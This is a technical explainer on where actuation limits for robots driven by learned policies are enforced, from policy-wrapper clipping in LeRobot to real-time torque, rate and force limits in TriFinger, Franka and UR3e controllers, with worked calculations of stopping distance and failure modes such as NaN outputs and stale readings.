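# Where robot actuation limits are enforced: policy wrapper, controller, firmware or hardware

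## How commands reach the motors, and where a limit can sit

Electric motors turn a robot arm's joints. On a conventional industrial robot, a programmer specifies the motions in advance, so an engineer can look up the highest speed the program will command. A learned policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns observations (camera images, joint angles, an instruction in words) into commands for the robot. Inspecting the network does not reveal the largest command it might issue, so a robot with a learned policy needs limits on position, speed, torque, force and power. Each limit has to be enforced somewhere between the policy's output and the motor.

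Actuation limits can be enforced in several places. Code around the policy can check each command, and so can the controller that turns commands into joint torques. The electronics that drive each motor can cap its current. Manufacturers of commercial arms also build in their own limits. The hardware sets some too, since a small motor cannot push hard whatever the software commands. Because of the path a command takes to the motors, a rule such as "no faster than 0.5 m/s" protects people and equipment much better in some of these places than in others.

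### From the policy to the joint

A policy that outputs target joint angles typically does so 10 to 50 times a second, which is slow for motor control, because each output requires a pass through a large network. Many policies therefore predict a batch of actions at once. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), the network runs on a remote machine and returns ten targets per request, enough for about a third of a second of motion at the intended 30 Hz. The actual rate in bench measurements was 18.5 to 19.9 Hz.

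The targets first reach the policy wrapper, which is ordinary code that checks or alters commands before sending them on. It usually runs in the same process as the policy. Its simplest operation is clipping, which replaces a command outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value. A wrapper can also run several checks in sequence. In *ARTS* (2026), a three-arm platform for surgical research, a solver finds joint speeds that respect the joints' position limits, and a second program then bounds each joint's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

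The stages below the policy run faster than it does, so software has to supply the commands in between. In *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), the policy produces 25 actions a second and the UR3 arm takes 125 commands a second, so the software splits each 40 ms action into five evenly spaced sub-steps.

Next comes the real-time controller, which turns commands into joint torques or positions at a fixed high rate, often 1,000 times a second. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, ran a 50 Hz policy on a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint research arm, in this way. For every output of the policy the controller ran twenty times, and each time it computed

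τ = Kp(q_des − q) − Kd·q̇ + τ_ff

where q_des is the target angle, q the measured angle, q̇ the measured speed and τ_ff a feedforward torque, added without reference to the error. Kp behaves like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and Kd like a damper. The controller then clipped the torque and applied a rate limit, a cap on how fast a command may change, of 990 Nm per second.

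A slow policy can handle contact only because of these fast inner loops. A policy in *Wrench-ACT* (2026) commanded contact forces at 50 Hz without oscillating and completed an industrial connector task in 80% of trials. Success fell to 36% when the policy ran at 30 Hz.

The last electronic stage is the motor drive, which sets the current in one motor. Its firmware is stored in the drive and runs without the control computer. In *AthenaZero*, Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026) give timings for the whole path on a two-armed robot that throws and catches baseballs. A planner outside the real-time loop feeds a host computer running at 1 kHz. A message to the drives and back takes about 650 microseconds. The drives update their position and velocity loops 4,000 times a second and their current loop 16,000 times. The drive converts a torque to a current by dividing by the motor's torque constant,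 and the gears then multiply the motor's torque at the joint.

A torque limit that software enforces through current is only as accurate as the torque constant it relies on. Morgan and colleagues measured a constant of 0.099 Nm per ampere on one of their motors, where the manufacturer's figure was 0.115. The host's safety layer on AthenaZero caps the positions, velocities and torques that it sends, but the drive computes the spring-and-damper law itself and adds the result to the torque in the message. With a shoulder stiffness of 400 Nm per radian, the highest that the team reached, a target 0.2 radians away from the joint's measured angle adds 80 Nm, in a joint whose peak torque is 90 Nm. Capping the torque in the message therefore does not cap the torque at the motor unless another check bounds the gap between target and measured angle. The drives' current limit does bound the motor torque,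 because they supply at most 70 A to motors with a peak rating of 130 A.

### What a limit can restrain

Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists separate maximum values for the position, speed, acceleration, jerk, torque and rate of change of torque of each joint on the Research 3. Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* includes limits on momentum, stopping time, stopping distance, force and power. The lists are long because limiting one quantity leaves most of the others unrestricted.

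A limit on position does not limit speed, because an arm can cross even a small permitted box at any speed. The speed allowed by a limit on step size depends on how often steps arrive. The experiments in *StairVLA* (2026) allowed the tool at most 0.05 m per step and ran one task at 8 Hz and another at 20 Hz, so the same setting permitted 0.4 m/s in the first task and 1 m/s in the second. They also capped joint speed at 25° per second.

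A speed limit does little to limit acceleration. Joint 1 of the Franka arm may turn at up to 2.62 rad/s in either direction. A controller that reversed it from one extreme to the other within a millisecond would stay within the speed limit but require an acceleration of 5,240 rad/s², more than five hundred times Franka's limit of 10. An acceleration limit doesn't cap speed either, since a joint that accelerates gently for long enough can reach any speed its motor allows.

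Torque is the turning effort at a joint, in newton-metres. A torque limit is a poor speed limit, because a constant torque on a joint that meets no resistance keeps speeding it up until friction or the motor's top speed prevents further acceleration. On the AthenaZero shoulder, that top speed is 66 rad/s, about ten turns a second. A torque limit is better at limiting contact force, the push in newtons that an object or a person feels, but the force also depends on where contact happens. For a single joint pushing at right angles, Franka's limit of 87 Nm produces about 109 N at a point 0.8 m from the joint's axis and 435 N at 0.2 m. Limiting force is useful in slow contact. In *ENPIRE* (2026), where robots practise unattended at eight stations, it makes a robot stall on a bad contact instead of pushing hard enough to damage the hardware.

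A tighter torque limit would have made little difference to the peak forces in an impact test by Morgan and colleagues. They swung a 1 kg pendulum into the wrists of AthenaZero and a Franka Research 3, five times each, at a relative speed of 1.2 m/s. Both arms were only holding up their own weight, so neither was driving towards the pendulum. The peak force was 124 N on AthenaZero and 208 N on the Franka. The effective mass at the point of impact was 0.83 kg for AthenaZero and 3.3 kg for the Franka, whose figure includes the inertia of its motors as magnified by the gears (reflected inertia). As Morgan and colleagues point out, a controller can change how heavy the arm feels only after it has measured the contact, which is too late to soften the initial impact.

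Power is force multiplied by speed, so a limit of 80 W permits 80 N at 1 m/s and 800 N at 0.1 m/s. At standstill it permits any force, because the power is zero. An arm that has trapped a hand against a table is at a standstill, which is why a power limit cannot replace a force limit. Universal Robots describes its limit on tool force as being for "clamping situations".

### Four questions to ask of each layer

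Once an engineer has chosen which quantity to limit, the choice of layer depends on which measurements reach the layer, how fast it acts, which components it shares with the thing it guards against, and who can change its settings.

Lower layers of the control system have less information to work with. Code near the policy can use camera images and the pose of the whole arm, so it can enforce a rule such as "keep the gripper 5 cm above the table". Each drive on the WAM, a cable-driven arm made by Barrett, has a sensor for the motor's angle, power electronics that regulate its current, and a small processor. A drive that measures only its own motor's angle and current can cap current very precisely, but it cannot compute the gripper's height, which also depends on the other joints. Whether it can detect a collision depends on the transmission. An arm is backdrivable if its friction and reflected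 inertia are low enough for a modest outside force to move it, and on such an arm a push on the link shows up in the motor current. With stiff, high-friction gears, much of that signal is lost. Backdrivability also matters for a reflex, a stop that the robot triggers itself when measured or estimated forces pass a threshold, because an arm with poor force estimates needs either extra sensors or a high threshold.

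Layers closer to the motors act faster and more regularly, and regularity matters at least as much as speed. The control loop in *StairVLA* waits whenever it runs out of actions and the model is still computing the next batch, so a check inside that loop waits too. Even without a neural network, Barrett warns, an ordinary operating system may pause the control program for tens or hundreds of milliseconds, and the WAM's drives keep applying the last torque they received. A watchdog, a timer that triggers a safe reaction when expected messages stop arriving, is meant for this case but does not protect against a wrong message that arrives on time.

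A limit is independent if it still works when the component it guards against has failed, which depends on what the two share. Independence also depends on the fault. A clipping function in the same process as the policy will still clip a bad output from the network, but a crash or hang stops the policy and the clipping together. Two limits in different programs don't give double protection if both read the same joint sensor and that sensor has slipped. One fault that disables two protections at once is a common-cause failure. *Common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, warns that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. Barrett addresses this on the WAM with a separate embedded computer in the base that monitors speeds, commanded torques and the health of the control program.

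The limit of 990 Nm per second in Bronars and colleagues' controller is set in a software library, where anyone with access to the code can edit it. Franka's own limit on the same quantity, 1,000 Nm per second, is part of the arm's system. During training, Bronars and colleagues tuned for policies that never broke the position, speed or torque limits in simulation, but they accepted a violation rate of up to 0.2 for the torque-rate limit because the real robot would enforce it anyway. A limit that an experimenter can easily loosen gives weaker assurance than one that requires a manufacturer's tool or a new gearbox to change, even if the two values are the same.

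### What delay costs in distance

The question of speed is the easiest to put into figures. Suppose an arm moves at speed v when it crosses some limit. The layer that enforces the limit checks every T seconds, and a further delay L passes between the check and the start of braking. The arm then slows at a constant rate a. The distance it travels before standstill is

d = v(T + L) + v²/(2a)

This is the worst case for timing, in which the arm crosses the limit just after a check and a full interval passes before the next one. The formula also assumes constant speed until braking begins, then constant deceleration. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) makes the same two assumptions to calculate how far a robot must stay from a person.

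This example compares two layers at an acceleration of a = 9 m/s². One checks every 100 ms and needs another 100 ms to respond, while the other checks every 1 ms and needs another 1 ms to respond.

| Speed | Braking alone | Total, 100 ms + 100 ms | Total, 1 ms + 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 3.5 mm | 53 mm | 4 mm |
| 1 m/s | 56 mm | 256 mm | 58 mm |
| 2 m/s | 222 mm | 622 mm | 226 mm |

At 1 m/s, the robot needs 56 mm to brake. The slow layer's delay adds 200 mm to that, and the fast layer's adds 2 mm. The delay adds proportionally more at low speed, where braking distance is short and the robot covers nearly all of its stopping distance before it starts to brake.

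The braking figure is optimistic, because 9 m/s² is Franka's limit on the acceleration a user may command at the tool, not a measured braking rate. The robot in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) took 0.1 s to react to a stop command and 0.43 s to come to rest; an arm that needed 0.43 s to stop from 1 m/s at a constant rate would travel 215 mm while braking. The delay also includes more than the processor's cycle time. For a robot cell guarded by a laser scanner, *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) counts the scanner's response time, the industrial controller's cycle time and the time the brakes take to engage. Safety calculations have to use the worst-case value for each part rather than an average, as *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* stresses.

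The assumption that speed stays constant before braking is the more dangerous of the two, because a faulty command may be accelerating the arm during the delay. If the arm accelerates at 9 m/s² throughout the delay, it is moving at 2.8 m/s when the slow layer starts braking, and the total distance grows from 256 mm to about 820 mm. For the fast layer, the total grows from 58 mm to about 60 mm.

An engineer can also fix the distance and solve the formula for the speed. Under the original assumptions, an arm that must stop within 100 mm can move at up to about 0.45 m/s if the slow layer enforces the limit, or about 1.3 m/s if the fast layer does. Some commercial arms limit their speed this way continuously. For example, the stopping-distance limit in Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* lowers the arm's speed during motion so that it can always stop within the set distance.

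## Limits in the policy wrapper

The policy wrapper is the first place after the policy network where an engineer can put a limit. It is also the easiest, because a limit there takes a few lines of code and no access to the robot's internals. The drawback is that the wrapper shares a lot with the policy.

### Clipping in LeRobot

LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source library for robot learning. Programs command a robot through its `send_action` function, which on most supported arms takes a target position for each joint. Hugging Face's *Action Representations* gives absolute positions as the default, so one bad output can specify a position at the far end of a joint's range.

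An optional setting, `max_relative_target`, limits how far a target may lie from the joint's present position. The code change that introduced it, *Add safety limits on relative action target*, contains the whole calculation. For a joint with measured position q, target g and setting m, the code

1. reads q from the motor;
2. computes the difference g − q;
3. replaces the difference with m if it is above m, or with −m if it is below −m;
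4. adds the result to q and sends the sum to the motor as the new target.

The code logs a warning if clipping has changed the target. In the current version, `send_action` also returns the target that it actually sent.

Suppose a joint is at 20°, the policy outputs 110° and m is 10°. The code cuts the difference from 90° to 10° and sends a target of 30°. If the policy keeps outputting 110° and the joint keeps up, the target rises by 10° each step, and the joint reaches 110° after nine steps, or 0.3 seconds at 30 Hz. This clipping slows the joint's move to a wrong position but doesn't prevent it. It works better against an isolated bad output, because the joint moves about 10° at most before the next good output brings it back.

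At 30 Hz, a limit of 10° per step allows commands equivalent to 300° per second (5.2 rad/s), twice the maximum for joint 1 of the Franka arm. Whether a joint reaches that speed depends on its motor. The speed cap also rises with the loop rate, as it did in *StairVLA*. VideoSDK, which sells software for operating robots remotely, warns its users that its own per-step limit has the same effect.

To cap speed at 30° per second when running at 30 Hz, an experimenter could set m to 1°, but m also affects force. A position-controlled motor pushes harder the further it is from its target, so a very small m can leave the arm too weak to lift its own weight. A larger m lets a policy build up force against an obstacle even though every command passes the check.

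Hugging Face's *Robots*, the current reference page for the LeRobot library, gives `None` as the default for `max_relative_target`, which means no clipping. This applies to the SO-100 and SO-101, the low-cost arms that share LeRobot's main arm class, and to the Koch, LeKiwi, OpenArm, OMX and Reachy 2 robots. The configuration for the Unitree G1, a humanoid, lists stiffness, damping and a 4 ms control interval, but not `max_relative_target`. Users therefore can't turn on this limit for the G1, though the robot may have limits elsewhere.

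Where the setting exists, anyone who can start the program can change it. *Teleoperation*, a tutorial from the arm maker Trossen Robotics on controlling a robot by moving a second arm by hand, sets it to 5 for the user's first "SAFE" session. The tutorial says this may make motion less smooth, and tells users to remove the limit on the command line once they feel confident.

### Limits inside the emergency stop

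In reinforcement learning a policy learns by trial and error, so bad commands are a normal part of training. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, trained policies on a UR3 e-series arm. The arm follows position commands stiffly, so a target slightly inside a solid object produces a large contact force. The arm already had an emergency stop, but it acts only at the extremes of the robot's capabilities, interrupts the whole training session and requires a person to reactivate the robot. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues wanted milder limits that the robot would reach first, so that it could train with little supervision.

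Their code makes three checks before it sends a command to the arm. It tests whether any set of joint angles would put the tool at the commanded position, then whether the joints can get there in one time step without exceeding a speed limit. If the command fails either test, the code skips it and the arm stays where it is for that step. The remaining check ends the episode (one attempt at the task) if the measured contact force exceeds a maximum.

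The reachability and speed checks act before the arm moves, while the force check acts only after contact. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues count a collision whenever the force exceeds the maximum. While training an arm to fit a metal ring onto a bolt with 0.2 mm of clearance, they counted an average of 34 collisions per session with one type of force controller and 45 with the other. Each session had 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of motion at the policy's 20 Hz. After each collision, the force check ended the attempt but not the session.

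The order of the checks also matters because the published pseudocode checks force last and skips that check when a command fails an earlier one. An arm that is already pressing too hard would then keep pressing in place until a later command passes the reachability and speed checks.

Jung and Kim (2025), in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN*, put more layers of checks around a policy on a Doosan M0609, a six-joint collaborative arm. The policy chooses where to place the seven pieces of a puzzle, but only from placements that a program has already found feasible, about 2,484 out of 3,132. During motion, the software keeps each joint 5° or 10° inside its limits, rejects movements that would cause a collision in a geometric model, and confines the tool to a box measuring 1 m by 1 m by 0.8 m. An external force above 5 N triggers an emergency stop. A person can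 also stop the arm with a software command, a spoken Korean word or a button that cuts the power.

Oh and colleagues say that all emergency stops execute within 100 ms, with deceleration limited to 2 m/s². At that deceleration, an arm loses only 0.2 m/s in 100 ms, so it can't stop in that time if it is moving any faster. The 100 ms may instead be the delay before braking starts. In that case, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 100 mm before it brakes and another 250 mm while braking, and the contact force can rise far above the 5 N that triggered the stop. On either reading, a spoken stop command must take longer than 100 ms, because the speech recogniser receives audio in one-second pieces. Oh and colleagues report no collisions or joint-limit violations in 100 trials, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 3% per trial.

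The thresholds on the UR3 and the Doosan arm stay the same however well the policy performs. An older proposal made the limit depend on the policy's record. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, trained a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to swirl a cup of almonds without spilling them. They counted a time step as unsafe if the cup tilted beyond a set angle. They assumed that damage happens only in unsafe steps, and that the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit T. If p is the predicted fraction of unsafe steps, the expected damage is at most p × T in suitable units. To keep it within a tolerated amount D, the code sets

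T = D/p

and clips every torque to between −T and T. With D = 0.5, the value in most of the simulations, a policy that is unsafe half the time gets 1 Nm. One that is unsafe in a sixth of its steps gets 3 Nm, the highest limit they allowed. The prediction p includes a margin for the effect of the new torque limit and another for the policy's next update. Leaving out either margin broke the damage limit in simulation. T could rise by no more than 5% per round of training, so it needed at least 70 rounds to get from 0.1 to 3 Nm.

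The real PR2 dropped an average of 7.8 almonds in about eight minutes under this scheme, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. The guarantee was weaker on the real robot than in simulation. The method is supposed to start with T below D, so that the expected damage is tolerable even if every step is unsafe. Friction in the real arm forced Held and colleagues to start with T at 1.8 Nm and D at 1.3, so the worst-case argument did not cover the first round, although the measured damage stayed below D in all three runs.

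### Faults that defeat a wrapper

LeRobot's clip starts from the joint's measured position, so a stale reading shifts the permitted range. Suppose a joint is turning at 300° per second and the reading is 100 ms old, so the joint is 30° past the measured position. With m at 10°, the clip accepts a target 10° behind the measured position, which is 40° from the joint's actual position. Software that hides a failed reading makes this worse. VideoSDK tells developers to raise an error when a read fails, which stops the arm, because code that returns the last known value keeps the arm moving on outdated readings. The pseudocode by Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues has a mild form of the same weakness because it reads the contact force before the policy computes its action and checks that same reading afterwards.

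Wrong units can loosen a limit without any error message. Hugging Face lists degrees as the default unit for the SO arms but not for the Koch and OMX arms, which use a scale from −100 to 100 across each joint's calibrated range. A setting of 10 therefore means 10° on an SO-101 and 5% of the range on a Koch arm, or 13.5° for a joint with a range of 270°. Confusing degrees with radians causes a larger error. If an experimenter enters 10, meaning degrees, in a program that works in radians, the program permits 573° per step and the limit never takes effect. In VideoSDK's software, one declaration sets the units for the step limit, the position limits and the recorded data, so a mistake in it is a common-cause failure that affects all three.

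A neural network can also output NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer stores for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. Checking whether NaN is greater or less than a number always returns false. The UR3 pseudocode skips a command if the required joint speed is greater than the limit, so a command with a NaN speed passes the check.

Clipping doesn't reliably stop NaN either. LeRobot's original clip uses the minimum and maximum functions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, which return NaN if either input is NaN. The code then converts the target to an integer for the motor, and a NaN can become different integers on different processors. In plain Python, `min(x, 10)` returns NaN when x is NaN, but `min(10, x)` returns 10, so the argument order determines whether the robot receives an undefined command or a full step. A wrapper should therefore reject commands with non-finite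 values before clipping. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to running trained policies on real robots, recommends this order and suggests injecting a NaN to check whether the layer rejects it.

Even a correct check covers only the commands that pass through it. Before LeRobot's developers added clipping, the library's code for moving a robot by hand wrote targets straight to the motors, and they had to reroute it through `send_action`. A later script, Hugging Face's *Robot Environment for LeRobot Manipulation Tasks* (2025), also had a function that bypassed the check. To return the arm to a starting pose, it computes 50 evenly spaced positions and writes them directly to the motors, 15 ms apart. The trip takes about 0.75 seconds whatever its length, so a joint that is 180° from its starting pose turns at up to 240° per second. Each step is then about 3.7°, even if an experimenter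 has set m to 1°.

Limits can also be missing when people connect new hardware. Hugging Face's *Bring Your Own Hardware* guides users through adding their own robot to the LeRobot library. Users write the robot's `send_action` themselves, so it clips commands only if they include clipping. VideoSDK's ready-made adapters for LeRobot arms turn off VideoSDK's position limits, leaving its per-step limit as the only one that modifies commands.

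A wrapper can also accept a target that then triggers the robot's own limits. In *Joint Axis Saftey Check not working*, a post on the Universal Robots forum, a user reported that three checks in a program had accepted every randomly generated target, yet the robot sometimes went into a protective stop. The user noticed the problem only because the robot had its own limits, and the cause is unclear.

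If the process crashes, the arm's motion depends on the last command. A motor in position control moves to its last target and holds it. If LeRobot has clipped that target against a fresh reading, it is at most m from the joint's measured position, so the arm doesn't go far. A motor that last received a speed or torque command keeps applying it until a watchdog or another lower-level limit intervenes.

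Cleanup code is little help in a crash. OpenVINO's *Robot API Reference*, which documents a similar software interface, requires a robot's disconnect function to leave the hardware in a safe state, but if the operating system kills the process, that function never runs. The safe state is also hard to define. By default, LeRobot switches off the motors of most of its arms when it disconnects, so a raised arm falls. To prevent this, VideoSDK makes the arm hold its position.

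A delayed process is harder to notice than a crashed one because it resumes as normal. UniLabSim advises developers to put hard real-time checks in the controller that runs on the robot rather than in the training script. It also recommends cutting off the policy's output mid-run to test whether that controller enters its safe state.

### What the wrapper can do that lower layers can't

Some rules, such as keeping a cup upright or not damaging a fragile object, need information that only code near the policy has. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a safety layer that takes the shapes of nearby objects from perception software, combines them with what engineers already know about the robot, and adjusts the policy's actions to satisfy the resulting constraints. If a tool is already at the surface of a table and the policy's output would push it down and to the left, such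 a layer can remove the downward part and keep the motion to the left. The method has formal guarantees, but they depend on the geometry it receives, so the layer applies no constraint for an object that the cameras miss.

The wrapper can also correct a command and let the task continue. When the code from Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues skips an unreachable target, the robot loses one 50 ms step. An emergency stop on the same arm would have halted the session until someone restarted it.

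The wrapper can report the clipped command for use in training. Suppose again that the policy outputs 110° and the wrapper clips it to 30°. If the training data contain the 110°, the policy learns that a command for a large movement produces a small one. `send_action` returns the 30° so that the program can record it instead. Held and colleagues gave their network the current torque limit as an extra input, which helped the policy adapt faster when the limit changed.

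Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues also subtracted 10 points from the reward whenever a command broke one of their limits. In simulation, they trained eight versions of the policy with and without this penalty. The versions differed in how many controller settings they could adjust. The penalty reduced the average number of collisions per session in all eight. The largest reduction was from 392 to 183, and the smallest was from 457 to 451. The penalty also sped up learning. One version needed about 12,000 steps to reach a reward of 100 with the penalty, and as many as 20,000 without it.

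## Limits in the real-time controller

A limit in the policy's own process stops working if that process hangs, and it acts only when the policy produces an output. A real-time controller avoids both problems by enforcing the limit in a separate process that runs at a fixed high rate. It can stop the robot even if the policy crashes, and it reads the joints many times between policy outputs. A joint turning at 2.62 rad/s, the limit for joint 1 of the Franka arm, moves 3° between the outputs of a 50 Hz policy but only 0.15° between the cycles of a 1 kHz controller.

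### TriFinger's back-end

*TriFinger* (Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues, 2020) describes an open-source robot with three fingers and nine motors, built so that learning algorithms can run on it for days without supervision. Its software has three parts that can run in separate processes: a front-end for user code such as a policy, a back-end that sends every command to the robot, and a logger that records all inputs and outputs.

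Through the front-end, user code can append actions to a list of desired actions and read past actions and measurements. Every millisecond, the back-end passes the next desired action to a driver, which checks it, alters it if necessary and sends the result to the motor boards. The back-end adds that result to a list of applied actions. The front-end offers no other route to the motors, so user code can't skip the checks by accident, as LeRobot's script for returning an arm to its starting pose did. Comparing the two lists shows where a limit changed a command, and a policy can take the applied actions as an extra input.

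An action contains a torque for each joint and, optionally, a target angle with its own stiffness and damping. The driver computes the resulting spring-and-damper torque and adds it to the requested torque. On AthenaZero, the motor drives do this addition after the host has capped the requested torque, so the cap doesn't cover the spring-and-damper torque. On TriFinger, the computer has the total before it sends a command, so it can clip the total.

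Wüthrich and colleagues list five checks:

1. The back-end monitors the timing of actions in a real-time loop and shuts the robot down if the interval substantially exceeds 0.001 s.
2. The motor board has its own time-out and shuts the motors down if messages stop arriving, for instance because the computer has crashed.
3. If a joint passes a set angle, a position controller brings it back into the permitted range. This keeps the fingers from hitting the electronics.
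4. The software clips the torque to keep the motor current below a level that would overheat the motors.
5. The software adds artificial damping, a torque that opposes motion and grows with speed, to prevent excessive velocities.

The angle check acts only after the joint has crossed the limit, so a fast joint overshoots. Torque limits alone let an unobstructed joint keep speeding up, and the damping prevents this. If the largest permitted torque is τ_max and the damping coefficient is D, the two torques balance at a speed of τ_max/D. With τ_max at 0.4 Nm and D at 0.1 Nm per rad/s, the motor can't drive the joint beyond 4 rad/s. This works only if the software clips the requested torque before subtracting the damping. In the opposite order, a request for 100 Nm would still be far above the limit after the subtraction, so the clip would pass the full 0.4 Nm.

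None of the checks prevents collisions between fingers or with objects, because the hardware can withstand them.

When an action arrives late, the back-end shuts the robot down and raises an error, unless the user has configured it to repeat the previous action. Repeating a target angle holds the joint still, but repeating a torque keeps pushing the joint until damping or an obstacle balances the torque.

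The timing check only detects when the action list is empty, so it can be late to catch a hung policy. User code may append a whole sequence of actions at once, and a slow policy has to append several copies of each action to fill the time until its next output. If a policy appends 100 actions and then hangs, the back-end keeps executing them for 100 ms before it detects the problem.

To test the system, Wüthrich and colleagues trained a neural network from scratch on the robot for 700 attempts, or 23 minutes of motion, with no safety checks in the user code. The fingers moved jerkily and often collided at first, but by the end they reached their targets to within about 2 cm. In the 2020 Real Robot Challenge, teams remotely submitted code to run on shared TriFinger robots. Funk, Schaff and colleagues (2021) write in *Benchmarking Structured Policies and Policy Optimization for Real-World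 Dexterous Object Manipulation* that the design tolerates even random commands, though two of TriFinger's developers co-wrote the paper. This evidence supports combining software checks with sturdy hardware, but it doesn't show how much the checks contribute.

### Torque limits between policy outputs

The Franka controller that Bronars and colleagues used runs at 1 kHz, or twenty times for each output of the policy. In each cycle, its spring-and-damper law produces a torque τ*, and the controller then applies two limits:

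1. τ_c = τ*, clipped to between −τ_max and τ_max
2. τ_new = τ_old + (τ_c − τ_old), with the bracket clipped to ±0.99 Nm

The 0.99 Nm in the last step is the rate limit of 990 Nm per second multiplied by the cycle time of 0.001 s.

Clipping the target angle can't replace the controller's limits. Even when the target is within the permitted range, a blocked joint pushes toward it with a torque proportional to the joint's stiffness Kp and its distance from the target.

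The torque clip caps the joint's torque, and the rate limit slows its rise. Suppose a bad target calls for 80 Nm, as in the AthenaZero example. The torque can change by about 20 Nm in the 20 ms before the next policy output. If that output is good, the torque peaks near 20 Nm and then falls. If the policy repeats the bad target, the joint reaches 80 Nm after 81 ms. The rate limit also slows the fall in torque. A joint at 87 Nm needs 88 ms to return to zero, even if the policy reverses its command immediately.

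Lower stiffness also makes errors in the target less harmful. For a simplified joint with random, independent errors, Bronars and colleagues proved that the variance of the resulting position error is proportional to Kp/Kd, the ratio of stiffness to damping. In simulation, policies trained on demonstrations stacked blocks in 85% of attempts with low stiffness and high damping, compared with 39% at other settings.

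Limits on single commands can also miss a fault that develops over many commands. When Bronars and colleagues moved policies from simulation to the real arm, high stiffness combined with high damping often caused rapid oscillation, although the controller was stable under smooth commands. In the runs that oscillated, joint speed had a median standard deviation of 0.675 rad/s. A sinusoidal oscillation with that standard deviation peaks at about 0.95 rad/s, well below joint 1's speed limit. Lowering the policy rate from 100 Hz to 10 Hz reduced the share of runs that oscillated from 21.8% to 5.0%.

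### Force limits that shrink on contact

Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHaRe-RL* that low stiffness can't limit the contact force if the policy can set a target far from the arm's current position. They trained a UR3e arm to insert industrial connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. The policy sets targets 10 times a second. A 500 Hz controller converts them into a force along each axis and a torque around it, which it sends to the arm's own force controller.

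A force limit low enough for contact would make the arm sluggish in free space. Stranghöner and colleagues therefore made the limit depend on the measured contact force F:

F_lim = F_max · [α_min + (1 − α_min)·e^(−F/θ)]

Without contact, the limit is F_max, set to 30 N. As the contact force F grows, the limit shrinks towards a floor of α_min·F_max, and θ determines how quickly. The values were chosen so that the limit and the force both settle at 5 N. The torque limit around each axis falls from 10 to 0.5 Nm.

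The floor keeps the force from oscillating. Suppose the arm pushes on something rigid, so that each cycle's measured force equals the limit from the cycle before. With no floor, a 30 N push would cut the next limit almost to zero. The contact force would vanish, the limit would return to 30 N, and the arm would strike the surface repeatedly. With α_min at 0.12 and θ chosen to give 5 N, the successive forces are 30, 3.6, 6.8, 4.1, 6.0 and 4.4 N, which converge on 5 N.

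The real arm settled more slowly than this idealised calculation suggests, because the measurements are noisy and the controller smooths them. In 20 trials, Stranghöner and colleagues commanded 20 N against a rigid stop, and the force took 0.303 s on average, or about 150 controller cycles, to come within 1 N of the 5 N target. The method works well against sustained pushing but is too slow to soften the first impact.

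They also compared the shrinking limit with a fixed limit on the gap between the target and the measured pose, which bounds the force at all times. When people steered the arm to collect demonstrations, they succeeded 100% of the time with the shrinking limit, in an average of 4.5 s, and 90% of the time with the fixed one, in 5.2 s. The fixed limit is somewhat slower but does not need a force measurement. The UR3e's force sensor is in the wrist, so if the forearm hits something, the measured force hardly changes and the shrinking limit stays near 30 N. The limits also apply to each axis separately, so 5 N on all three axes combines into a push of 8.7 N.

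### Scaling all joints together

Some policies change the stiffness and damping during a motion, which can call for more torque than the motors can supply. Kumar and Prakash (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, added an actuator-limit governor that scales the torques down. It splits the torque for each joint into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + β·τ₁

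Here τ₁ is the torque from the adjustable part of the stiffness and damping, and τ₀ is the remaining torque, including what holds up the arm's weight. The governor uses the largest β between 0 and 1 that keeps every joint within its limit.

Suppose one joint has a limit of 43.5 Nm, with τ₀ = 20 and τ₁ = 47, and another has a limit of 6 Nm, with τ₀ = 2 and τ₁ = 5. β can be at most 0.5 for the first joint and 0.8 for the second, so both use 0.5 and receive 43.5 and 4.5 Nm. Clipping each joint separately would give 43.5 and 6 Nm, which changes the balance between the joints and therefore the direction in which the tool pushes. Using the same β for both joints also preserves the conditions that Kumar and Prakash used to prove that the motion is stable.

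The governor was tested on a Franka Research 3 at 1 kHz, with the robot's torque limits halved in software to 43.5 Nm for the first four joints and 6 Nm for the other three. The torques reached these limits in three of five test motions without the governor and in none with it.

The governor can't keep a joint's torque within its limit if τ₀ alone exceeds that limit, which might happen when the gripper holds a heavy load. The stability proof assumes that the arm moves freely, so it does not cover an arm that pushes against an object.

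### Solving for a permitted acceleration

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that enforces limits on position, speed, torque and self-collision together. The filter first converts the policy's output into joint torques. It then solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation with a squared-error objective and linear constraints, to find the joint accelerations closest to the policy's command that meet every constraint. Finally, it uses a model of the robot's masses to compute the torques that produce those accelerations.

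To keep a joint below an upper speed limit and an upper position limit, the filter requires its acceleration to satisfy

q̈ ≤ λ(q̇_max − q̇)

q̈ ≤ −λq̇ + (λ²/4ζ²)(q_max − q)

where λ sets how late and how sharply the filter may act, and ζ is at least 1. Take λ = 20 per second, ζ = 1 and a joint moving towards its position limit at 1 rad/s. At 0.3 radians from the limit, the joint may still accelerate at 10 rad/s². At 0.1 radians, it must brake at 10 rad/s² or more. The joint therefore slows down before it reaches the limit, whereas TriFinger's angle check corrects it afterwards.

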